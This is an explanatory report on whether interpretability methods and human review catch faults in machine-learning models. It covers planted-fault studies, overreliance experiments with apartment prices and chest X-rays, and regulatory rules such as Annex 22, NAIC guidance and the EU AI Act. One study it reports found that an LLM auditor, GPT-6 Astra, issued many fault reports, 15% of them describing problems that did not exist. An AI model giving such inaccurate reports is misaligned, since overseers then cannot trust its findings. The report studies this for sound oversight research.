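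*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper describes similar results for neural networks. In one demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language network with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could still tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, which might have led a reader to conclude that the network understood sentiment.

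*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on a randomised network and checking whether the real one gives a clearly stronger result. For a ship-power model, an engineer could train a second model on data with the power measurements shuffled, then show colleagues both sets of curves without labels. If they can explain the scrambled model's curves just as readily, their explanations of the real ones should count for little. The paper also points to psychology, where researchers responded to many false findings by registering their hypotheses before collecting data.

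These results show that explanation methods can produce plausible explanations when there is nothing to explain, but they don't measure how often an inspection would miss a real fault. To measure that, researchers have to put faults in models on purpose and see whether the inspection finds them.

### Planting faults on purpose

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a marker, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to all the training images in one category. The models relied on the marker so heavily that adding it to an ordinary image moved the image into that category more than 85% of the time.

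When the researchers knew about the tag and supplied images that contained it, attribution methods highlighted it fairly well. Without such images, the explanations gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong, and none of the methods reliably handled the blurred background. The methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that ignored it.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they would be to recommend each model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who didn't know what fault to look for, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. Explanations made these people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only one method, which tests for a concept the user names in advance, brought the median down to 2.

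The study covers only images, and others have disputed how broadly its conclusion applies. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares the explanations of faulty and sound models in a different way and concludes that some explanation methods may reveal a fault nobody has already identified.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) reports much better results on tabular data. Liu and Yang trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability from 25 inputs, then made three faulty copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk of a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one made the predicted risk jump suddenly at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The faults were large. In the subgroup copies, for example, a risk of 20% in the original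 model became about 8%.

The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each. It could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, and its instructions didn't mention planted faults. It found the fault in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models. A conventional program found all 24 faults, though Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of fault to look for.

Several differences could explain why these audits succeeded where the image explanations failed. A stroke model has 25 named inputs that an auditor can change one at a time, while a hospital tag is a patch of pixels that nobody has listed as an input. The auditor also queried the model directly instead of reading attributions, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. And most of the planted faults were blatant, so the results are weak evidence that such audits would catch small ones.

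The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. Most of the failures were real jumps that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. An organisation would waste much of its effort if it acted on every report, but it might miss the important one if it got used to dismissing them.

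The auditor was also asked for relationships that a doctor would not expect, and it listed 601 from the sound models. Only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. The auditor's descriptions of the models were very accurate, so the models themselves had apparently learned a lot of noise. An expert who gave a plausible medical explanation for each relationship would usually have been wrong.

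### Criteria for a sound check

None of these studies sets out a complete procedure, but together they suggest six criteria. The evidence is strongest for testing an inspection with planted faults and for repeating the inspection after the model is retrained. None of the studies tested whether an inspection that meets all six criteria reduces failures in service. For a ship-power model, the criteria might work as follows.

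1. The engineers write down what they expect before anyone draws a curve. They might require that going from 12 to 15 knots in calm water multiplies the power by between 1.7 and 2.2. They should also record where they have no expectation, perhaps for trim, so that a reasonable-looking trim curve can't count in the model's favour.

2. They confirm that the explanation is faithful on the point that matters. If an attribution suggests that a stronger headwind raises the prediction, they increase the headwind in the model's input and see whether it does. They can also try out an attribution method beforehand on simple models whose workings they know, such as the handcrafted ones in *XAI-Units* (2025).

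3. They use realistic inputs. This means starting from recorded voyages, changing one input only as far as similar voyages allow, and marking where the records run out. If the owner plans to sail in new conditions, the engineers test those separately and treat the results as less certain. They also compare predictions with measured power for real groups of voyages, such as heavily loaded ones in strong headwinds.

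4. They show that the inspection can find faults. A colleague plants errors in some copies of the model, including errors only just large enough to matter at sea, and mixes these with sound copies. The inspector doesn't know which is which, and the colleague counts both the missed faults and the false alarms. A handful of faults is not enough. An inspector who finds ten out of ten could still have a true detection rate of only about 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05.

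5. They repeat the inspection on retrained models and with a second method that answers the same question. If a headwind raises the predicted power in eight retrained models and lowers it in two, the records don't settle the effect, even if the model they plan to use is one of the eight.

6. They decide in advance what each failure will lead to. A headwind curve that slopes the wrong way might block approval, while a poor speed curve below 10 knots might only restrict the model to higher speeds. Otherwise a team with a deadline can treat a failed expectation as a discovery about ships. Occasionally it will be one, so the team should also agree beforehand what evidence, such as new measurements at sea, would justify changing the expectation.

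## Do people catch a model's errors when they can see how it works?

Someone who can read every coefficient of a model may still overlook a mistake, or accept it because the model's arithmetic is easy to follow. *Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* looks for cases where physicians submit a diagnosis that matches an incorrect AI suggestion on their screen. The study's researchers expected live AI help to increase both accuracy and overreliance.

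### Pricing apartments with an open or a hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most careful experiments on this question, four preregistered studies with 3,800 people in total. Participants recruited online estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which had either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients as well as its prediction (an open model), and others saw only the prediction (a hidden one). Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

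The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula explained 82% of the variation in prices, but it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to see who would correct the formula's price. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom.

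In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more, ten ordinary ones followed by two unusual ones. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group worked without a model. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments, excluding the practice round.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error against the sale price |
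|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, open | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, open | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who could see the two-input model's coefficients were much better at anticipating its predictions. The test statistics imply an effect size of about 0.9, which is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Seeing the eight-input model's coefficients didn't help, and the people who saw them guessed its predictions worse than any other group.

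Being able to anticipate the model did not make people follow it more closely. The researchers expected estimates to stay closer to the open two-input model than to the hidden eight-input one, but the effect size was only 0.06, in the opposite direction. Participants said they were slightly more confident in the open model. Having a model mattered far more than seeing how it worked, though participants would have done better to copy either model, whose average error was about $180,000.

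On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's coefficients gave estimates about $37,000 closer to its inflated price than people with a hidden model did, an effect size of 0.19. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. One model priced it at about $1.2 million and the other at about $1.1 million. People with a model made larger errors on this apartment than people without one, and those who saw the coefficients made the largest.

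The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were similar, but the effect on the three-bathroom apartment was larger, at 0.34.

### What changed when people estimated first

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments on their own before they heard of any model. They then saw the model's prediction beside their first estimate and could revise it. This time, people who could see how the model worked corrected its errors on the unusual apartments about as well as people who could not.

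Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations. A screen full of coefficients might distract people from the odd layout, which participants in the third experiment had already had a chance to notice. People might also have been *anchoring*, or staying close to a number they had just considered. In the first two experiments, that number was their own guess at the model's prediction. People who could see how the model worked guessed accurately, so they would have anchored on a price that was far too high. People who couldn't see this wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and would have anchored on a better figure.

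The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between these explanations. Participants did not guess the model's prediction, so they could not be anchored to a guess. Half of them saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the open model valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people with the hidden model valued it at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

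This table shows how much closer people stayed to the inflated price of that apartment when they could see the coefficients.

| Experiment | Procedure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess the model's prediction first | 0.19 |
| 2 | The same, with lower prices | 0.34 |
| 3 | Price every apartment before meeting the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no message | Go straight to the model's prediction | 0.37 |
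| 4, with message | The same, with the odd layout pointed out | 0.00 |

The gap remained when there was no guess to anchor to and disappeared when the message drew attention to the layout, so distraction is the better explanation. The evidence for estimating first is weaker, because the third experiment also dropped the guessing step and cut the practice from ten apartments to three, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the first and third experiments. The message didn't fully solve the problem either, since an average of $1.27 million is still much closer to the model's figure than to the $816,000 it would give for one bathroom.

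The experiments are limited mainly by their participants and task. The participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. They priced one apartment at a time, and nobody asked them whether the formula was fit for use. A naval architect who spends a week reviewing a ship-power model before approval has more knowledge and time, and has to decide whether the model is fit for use. The experiments are more relevant to a loan officer or engineer who sees the model's predictions one by one after approval, though professionals might behave differently there too.

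### Clinicians with a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the histories and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

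Each clinician assessed two patients alone and six with an AI model's ratings. For three of the six, the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap over the X-ray that marked the areas the model had relied on. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

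Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the models changed that, in percentage points.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Clinicians with explanations still did much worse than clinicians with no model.

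A heatmap may be an especially poor way to reveal this kind of fault. It shows which parts of the image affected the model's output, but not why, so a clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model is responding to the patient's age. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A sentence stating that the model raises the probability of pneumonia at age 80 might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

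*Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output also led radiologists to make wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays.

### Data scientists with a faulty dataset

The clinicians, like the apartment buyers, judged single cases. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied something closer to a review before approval. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and a tool for inspecting the model, and let them explore on their own. The model used 1994 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six people inspected an additive model, which has a readable curve for each input, and five used SHAP values to inspect a set of boosted trees.

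The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. They then asked questions that touched on each one and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data are too old for present-day use | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases can't show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
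| Education recorded in two separate columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |

On average, people noticed about two and a half of the six problems. The question about old data nearly gave away the answer by asking whether a model trained on 1994 records would work today. The filled-in ages are a better test of whether people spot problems by inspection. The researchers had replaced the age of one in ten high earners with 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. The spike was plain on the graph, but most people accepted it. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

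Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw the same models and graphs but couldn't explore the data themselves. For about half of them, the researchers scrambled the input names in some of the explanations, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the scrambled versions were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, only 18% rated the model's readiness low and 14% were neutral.

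Many participants did not understand the graphs they were shown. Depending on the graph, between 2% and 6% could accurately explain the score on its axis, and around half had no correct idea of what it meant. People with the additive model read their graphs more accurately and with less mental effort than people with SHAP values. This favours models that are interpretable by design, although people with the additive model were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about it. Participants who had used machine learning for longer, and those who read the graphs better, were somewhat less willing to deploy the model. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so it only weakly suggests that training reviewers would help.

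Neither part of the study included people working without a tool, so the study shows that data scientists missed a lot with these tools, but not whether they would have missed more without them. The data scientists were also not experts on incomes, and nobody had asked them to write down what they expected to see.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a smaller study, had a more encouraging result. It reports interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners as they used a new explanation tool on a practical task. Most of them used it to answer questions successfully, although they struggled with background ideas such as how common each category was to begin with. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need a well-designed tutorial built into the tool. The two studies are compatible, because answering questions about a model is easier than noticing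 a fault nobody has mentioned.

### Dividing the work between reviewers and users

The researchers caught the apartment model's error most clearly. They saw from its coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed an apartment to exploit this. Seeing the same coefficients hindered participants who had to price that apartment. The researchers wanted to know how the model behaved in general, which coefficients show directly, while the participants needed to notice something odd about one apartment.

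This suggests that reviewers should look for faults in learned relationships before a model is approved. A reviewer can look at a whole curve, try invented cases and spend a week on it. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends this sort of work, such as checking whether age or race has a disproportionate influence overall, and comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions. But the data scientists also had curves and time, and seven of the 11 missed the spike at 38. A reviewer who had written down beforehand that income should change smoothly with age would have found it harder to decide that the spike made sense.

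People who supervise a model in use are better placed to notice what is unusual about a case, such as an impossible draught reading or a badly fouled hull. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest three ways to help them: using a second model to flag unusual inputs, asking people for their own estimate before they see the prediction, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks to see them. The first has the best support, although the researchers in the experiment already knew which apartments were unusual. An automatic detector would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones.

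If engineers have to estimate the power for every voyage first, the model hasn't replaced them. An organisation could instead ask for independent estimates on a random sample of voyages. This would also keep its engineers in practice, but it wouldn't protect the other voyages from the model's errors.

When a model is faulty, having a person check each output is a poor substitute for reviewing the model before it is used. With explanations, the clinicians gained 4.4 points from the standard model and lost 9.1 from the biased one, so by a rough calculation the benefit would disappear once about a third of the predictions were biased (4.4 / 13.5). Without explanations, it would disappear at about a fifth, though the study was too small to be sure that explanations make this difference. Either way, the clinicians did not filter out the bad predictions, so a rule that relies on a person to check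 each output would not have protected their patients, and someone needed to reject the biased model before it was used.

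## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

Many rules now require companies to explain their models, but "explain" can mean two things. A company may only have to document what its model does, or someone may have to check the model against domain knowledge and object if the two conflict. Suppose a company files a chart showing that its ship-power model predicts less power as the headwind strengthens. That would satisfy a documentation rule, but a rule requiring agreement with domain knowledge ought to prevent the model's use, because a ship needs more power to hold its speed against a stronger headwind.

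### A draft rule for medicine factories

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page draft about making medicines, is the rule that deals most directly with models replacing people. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is an international network of medicines inspectorates. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft in cooperation with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The consultation ran from July to October 2025. Once final, the annex will join the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, which inspectors use to interpret binding law. The draft uses "should" throughout.

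It covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must have learned from data, stay fixed while in use and always return the same output for the same input. A neural network that estimates how much moisture is left in a batch of powder would qualify. Manufacturers should not use generative AI, including large language models, in critical applications.

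An expert in the manufacturing process takes responsibility for a description of the model's task, including the data it will receive, rare variations in those data and the model's known limitations. The expert also defines the acceptance criteria, which are the results the model has to achieve. Both documents need approval before acceptance testing starts, so a team can't set the criteria to fit the results.

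The draft also includes safeguards to keep the test unbiased. Developers should never have access to the test data, and the manufacturer should record how many times anyone has used the data. If a company is too small to separate its staff in this way, anyone who may have seen the test data should work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

### At least as good as the people it replaces

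Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", sets the acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. If operators have been judging moisture by experience and nobody recorded their estimates, the manufacturer needs a trial in which operators estimate the moisture before a laboratory measures it. The trial should take place while the operators are still in practice.

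An average can satisfy the clause and hide a decline. In this invented example, the errors are in percentage points of moisture.

| | Share of batches | Operators' average error | Model's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common product | 90% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Rare product | 10% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| All batches | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The model cuts the overall error by a third but is clearly worse on the rare product. The draft says that test data should include every relevant subgroup, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence in the results, and that acceptance criteria may differ between subgroups. But it doesn't say whether the model has to match the old process in each subgroup. A cautious manufacturer should assume that it does, since patients who take the rare product gain nothing from better estimates for the common one.

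All the draft's example measures, such as the share of defective products a model catches, are for classifiers. A manufacturer with a regression model has to choose its own, and the choice between mean absolute error and root mean squared error can decide whether the model beats the operators. Under the draft, the system should also, where applicable, log a confidence score for each output, and the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. Many regression models give a single number with no such score, so the developers would have to add a measure of confidence, such as a range expected to contain the true value 95% of the time.

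Clause 4.3 is a sensible minimum, but it compares only performance, so the pneumonia models could have passed a similar test and still led to asthmatic patients being sent home.

### Reviewing the features

Section 8 of the draft addresses that problem. Under clause 8.1, the system should record during testing which features of the data contributed to each classification or decision. Where applicable, manufacturers should use attribution methods such as SHAP or LIME, or heat maps, all of which can mislead as described earlier. Under clause 8.2, approving the test results includes reviewing these features to ensure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features". The clause adds "and based on risk", which probably means that a riskier model needs a deeper review, because the draft elsewhere scales all its activities to risk.

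This goes beyond documentation, since someone has to judge whether the features make sense and can hold up approval if they don't. But relevance is a weak test. A history of asthma is relevant to a patient with pneumonia, so a reviewer who checked only for relevance would have accepted the asthma term, even though its direction was wrong. Drying time is just as relevant to moisture, so a model that predicts wetter powder after longer drying would also pass.

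The draft also does not say who should review the features, although it makes a process expert responsible for the intended use and the acceptance criteria and involves one in the test plan. A general clause calls for close cooperation between process experts, quality staff and data scientists, but a company could satisfy it without giving the process expert a veto. The draft does not require the reviewer to write down any expectations before seeing the attributions.

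A manufacturer could fix most of this within the current draft. A process expert must approve the acceptance criteria in advance, and the manufacturer may choose measures that suit the case. One criterion could therefore be that predicted moisture never rises with drying time, other things being equal, over the range of recorded batches. The expert would then have committed to the direction of the effect before anyone plotted it. But a failure would not automatically block the model, because the draft lets a manufacturer document, investigate and "fully justify" a missed criterion.

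### When a person checks the output

Under the draft, a manufacturer may test a model less if a human operator makes the final decision. The description of the model's use must then include the operator's responsibility, and the manufacturer should monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. It should also keep records of the operator's reviews, which may have to cover every output when the work is critical and the model is lightly tested.

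In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes how such checking failed at a client. The client's tool read reports of manufacturing incidents and proposed a risk class for each, which the quality team then approved. Incidents from a packaging site always came out as medium or low, though some should have been high risk. The tool had learned from a site that makes sterile products, and it gave lower scores to reports that lacked words such as "sterile".

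Each classification had looked plausible to the person approving it, and the reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared a few months of results. This is one consultant's account, but it fits the experiment in which clinicians failed to filter out a biased model's ratings. It also suggests a gap in the draft's safeguard. The quality team may well have been consistent, in which case monitoring its consistency would not have found the fault. The requirement to describe the model's input data in advance would have been more likely to expose it, because someone would have had to ask whether the packaging site's reports resembled the training data.

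### What may change before publication

After the consultation, which drew about 1,300 comments, the drafting group turned mainly to the models it had excluded. Responses suggested support for allowing generative AI, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page announces a workshop on how that might work, with an open day on 30 June 2026 and a closed one on 1 July. EMA asked experts how to validate a model that keeps learning, whether technical safeguards can reliably catch invented data, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. The six topics in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) include human oversight, validation and cybersecurity. None of their titles mentions explainability, so the workshop gives little indication of what will happen to section 8.

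Allowing adaptive models would weaken clause 8.2 unless the drafters also changed it. The review is part of approving test results, so it covers only the model as it was tested, and a model that keeps learning may rely on different features a month later.

EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the annex's expected publication date and record a plan to align the annex with forthcoming general guidance on good machine-learning practice. In early November, Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a consultation draft.

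### Insurance: a reason for every curve

US states regulate the prices of car and home insurance, and their laws usually require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which the state regulators belong, adopted a white paper in April 2021 on how to review the models behind those rates. NAIC (2025) reprints it in a draft manual for the association's reviewers. The white paper states that it does not change any legal standard, so a regulator who rejects a model has to rely on state law.

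The white paper lists the information a regulator may need and ranks it by level. Regulators need Level 1 information to begin a review and Level 2 information to continue reviewing all but the simplest models. They ask for Level 3 information when concerns remain, and for Level 4 when those concerns are serious and earlier answers haven't resolved them.

One item on the list is a "rational explanation" of why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the predicted losses. The white paper defines this as a plausible account that connects the variable with real circumstances or behaviour affecting the risk of loss, in terms a consumer or other educated layperson can readily understand. The explanation should give enough confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but it doesn't need to prove causation. For example, an insurer that used murder statistics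 to predict wind damage would have to explain the connection.

For generalized linear models, the family of weighted formulas that includes logistic regression, this explanation is a Level 3 item. A regulator can already read the direction of each effect from its coefficient. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), which covers random forests and boosted trees, raises the explanation to Level 1. Insurers should provide at least one plot for every variable, using partial dependence, accumulated local effects or Shapley values, and explain why the relationship is reasonable for any variable of concern. The appendix warns reviewers that partial dependence assumes the variables are independent. The NAIC later adopted another appendix for additive models (NAIC, 2024).

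The harder a model is to interpret, the earlier the insurer has to show the relationships it learned. This requirement is much closer to an inspection than the medicines draft is, because the reviewer considers the direction and shape of each effect. A reviewer would have seen the asthma term on a plot and asked for an explanation of why asthma should protect a patient.

An insurer could probably have answered that request too, because the definition requires only plausibility. The definition also combines two purposes. An explanation can help a regulator defend an approved rate to consumers, legislators or journalists, and it can make the regulator more confident that a correlation isn't spurious or temporary. A plausible explanation serves the first purpose whether or not the correlation is real.

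The white paper also lets regulators ask which variables the insurer tried and dropped, which is a better defence against spurious variables. A p-value of 0.001 is far weaker evidence if the insurer picked the variable as the best of 1,000 similar ones than if it tested only that one, because about one in 1,000 variables with no real effect would reach 0.001 by chance. But the list of dropped variables is a Level 4 item, which comes late in the process, so most reviews will never include it.

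NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, made the opposite objection in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*. It argued that an earlier draft would make companies show causation or intuitiveness for every rating factor, and that such a requirement has no basis in law and can't be introduced by a white paper. The adopted text calls proof of causation neither practical nor expected. If no rational explanation is available, the text says only that greater scrutiny may be appropriate, so a variable that nobody can explain may still be allowed.

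That seems a reasonable compromise. An unexplained variable may reflect real differences in cost, and banning it would make some low-risk customers pay more. But most of the unexpected relationships in Liu and Yang's stroke models did not hold in later patients, so unexplained variables deserve the extra scrutiny. Medical records from one dataset are only weak evidence about car insurance, though.

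The insurance material also has a rough counterpart to clause 4.3. At Level 2, an insurer using a tree-based model should explain why the model improves on the current rating plan, and the regulator should expect to see better predictions "or other sufficient reason for the change". The insurer compares the model with the current plan, not with human judgement, and can satisfy this test without improving accuracy.

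Much depends on who reads the filing, and many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own. The association's staff can help, but they don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and the 2025 draft manual would generally limit their reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states. The timing of reviews also varies, because some states approve rates in advance and others let insurers use them as soon as they file. The association has since drafted a broader questionnaire, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, with a section on high-risk models. It was in a pilot by spring 2026, according to Mitchell Williams' *NAIC 2026 Spring Meeting Summary* (2026).

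### Banks: an informed person who can object

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, for banks. The guidance predates the widespread use of neural networks in banking, but its definition of a model covers any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates.

The guidance, as issued in 2011, centred on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need technical competence and enough independence and standing in the bank for their objections to matter. The medicines draft has no equivalent for its feature review.

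Validators were to assess a model's conceptual soundness, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Assessing conceptual soundness included checking whether the choices behind the model were consistent with published research and sound industry practice. Where appropriate, banks were also to make small changes to the inputs and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range, which the guidance left to the bank to set. For a credit model, a validator might raise an applicant's income by 5% and check that the predicted risk of default falls slightly. This test compares a learned relationship with domain knowledge, and it queries the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

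SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance, not regulation. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions takes a similar approach in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which applies to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI and machine learning, and calls for controls matched to each model's risk and reviewers independent of the developers. Neither document contains a general rule that every learned relationship must match what experts expect.

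### Aviation: explanations designed for their readers

EASA bases its explainability objectives on a distinction between what investigators and pilots need to know. Under its 2024 concept paper, a company seeking approval should identify the groups other than end users who need to understand the system, describe what each group needs to know and choose methods that provide that information. The company should also record enough operating data for investigators to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

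EASA's explainability objectives require explanations that let pilots and controllers judge whether an output is appropriate. Users make this judgement with their own domain knowledge, one output at a time. The objectives don't require anyone to confirm before approval that the relationships the model has learned agree with aerodynamics. A company could meet these objectives with an excellent display for a model that has learned something wrong, and would have to rely on EASA's separate objectives for data, training and testing to prevent this.

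The concept paper is guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07* to turn this material into detailed specifications with accepted ways of complying.

### The EU AI Act: duties during use

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or pricing life and health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The duties largely exclude aircraft, which EASA still regulates.

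Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and limitations and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 does not require the model to be interpretable by design.

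Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the Act's term for a tendency to over-rely on the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

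Article 14 depends on domain knowledge, because noticing an anomaly requires some idea of what is normal. But it requires that people be able to notice errors, and the experiments with apartment prices and chest X-rays suggest that many of them won't. Warning people about automation bias may not be enough, since the message that worked in the apartment experiment pointed to a specific oddity in the case on the screen. The medicines draft is more realistic because it at least requires the manufacturer to monitor how the human reviewer performs.

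### Surveyors: a signed judgement about reliability

Surveyors are a useful comparison because a property valuation is an expert's estimate that a regression model can easily imitate. Their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, published *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* in 2025, and the standard took effect on 9 March 2026. It binds the institution's members and the firms it regulates when AI output materially affects their services, and those who ignore it risk disciplinary action.

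Surveyors need a basic understanding of how AI systems work and fail, including their biases. Before relying on an output, they must use their professional judgement to decide whether it is reliable, and record in writing the assumptions and concerns behind that decision. Where a system produces too many outputs to check individually, the firm must check random samples. The firm must also tell clients in advance when it will use AI and for what.

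The surveyor therefore has to compare the output with domain knowledge, and a named person is responsible for the result. But the surveyor checks the valuation, not the model's coefficients. A surveyor with local experience would probably question $1.5 million for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. If the model overvalued second bathrooms by 5%, the error would be much harder to catch, because each valuation would look reasonable.

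### How the requirements compare

| Rule | Who must understand what | When | Does it bind? | Agreement with domain knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 22 (PIC/S draft) | Process expert: the task and acceptance criteria. Unnamed reviewer: the features used | Before approval of test results | Draft guidance | Partly: features must be relevant, but nobody has to check their direction |
| US insurance white paper (NAIC) | State regulator: how each variable affects predicted losses | During rate review | Guidance; state law decides | Yes, as a plausible explanation |
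| SR 11-7 (2011 text) | Independent validators: assumptions, limits, response to inputs | Before and during use | Supervisory guidance | Partly: outputs should stay in an expected range |
| Guideline E-23 | Independent reviewers: the model and its risks | Throughout the model's life, from May 2027 | Supervisory guideline | No general rule |
| EASA concept paper | Developers, certifiers, investigators and users: whatever each needs | Development, operation and after incidents | Guidance; specifications proposed | Only through the user's judgement of outputs |
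| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation using the system and its overseers: output, limits, anomalies | During use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Only through the overseer's judgement |
| Surveyors' standard | Surveyor: whether the output is reliable | Before relying on it | Yes, for members and regulated firms | Yes, for outputs |

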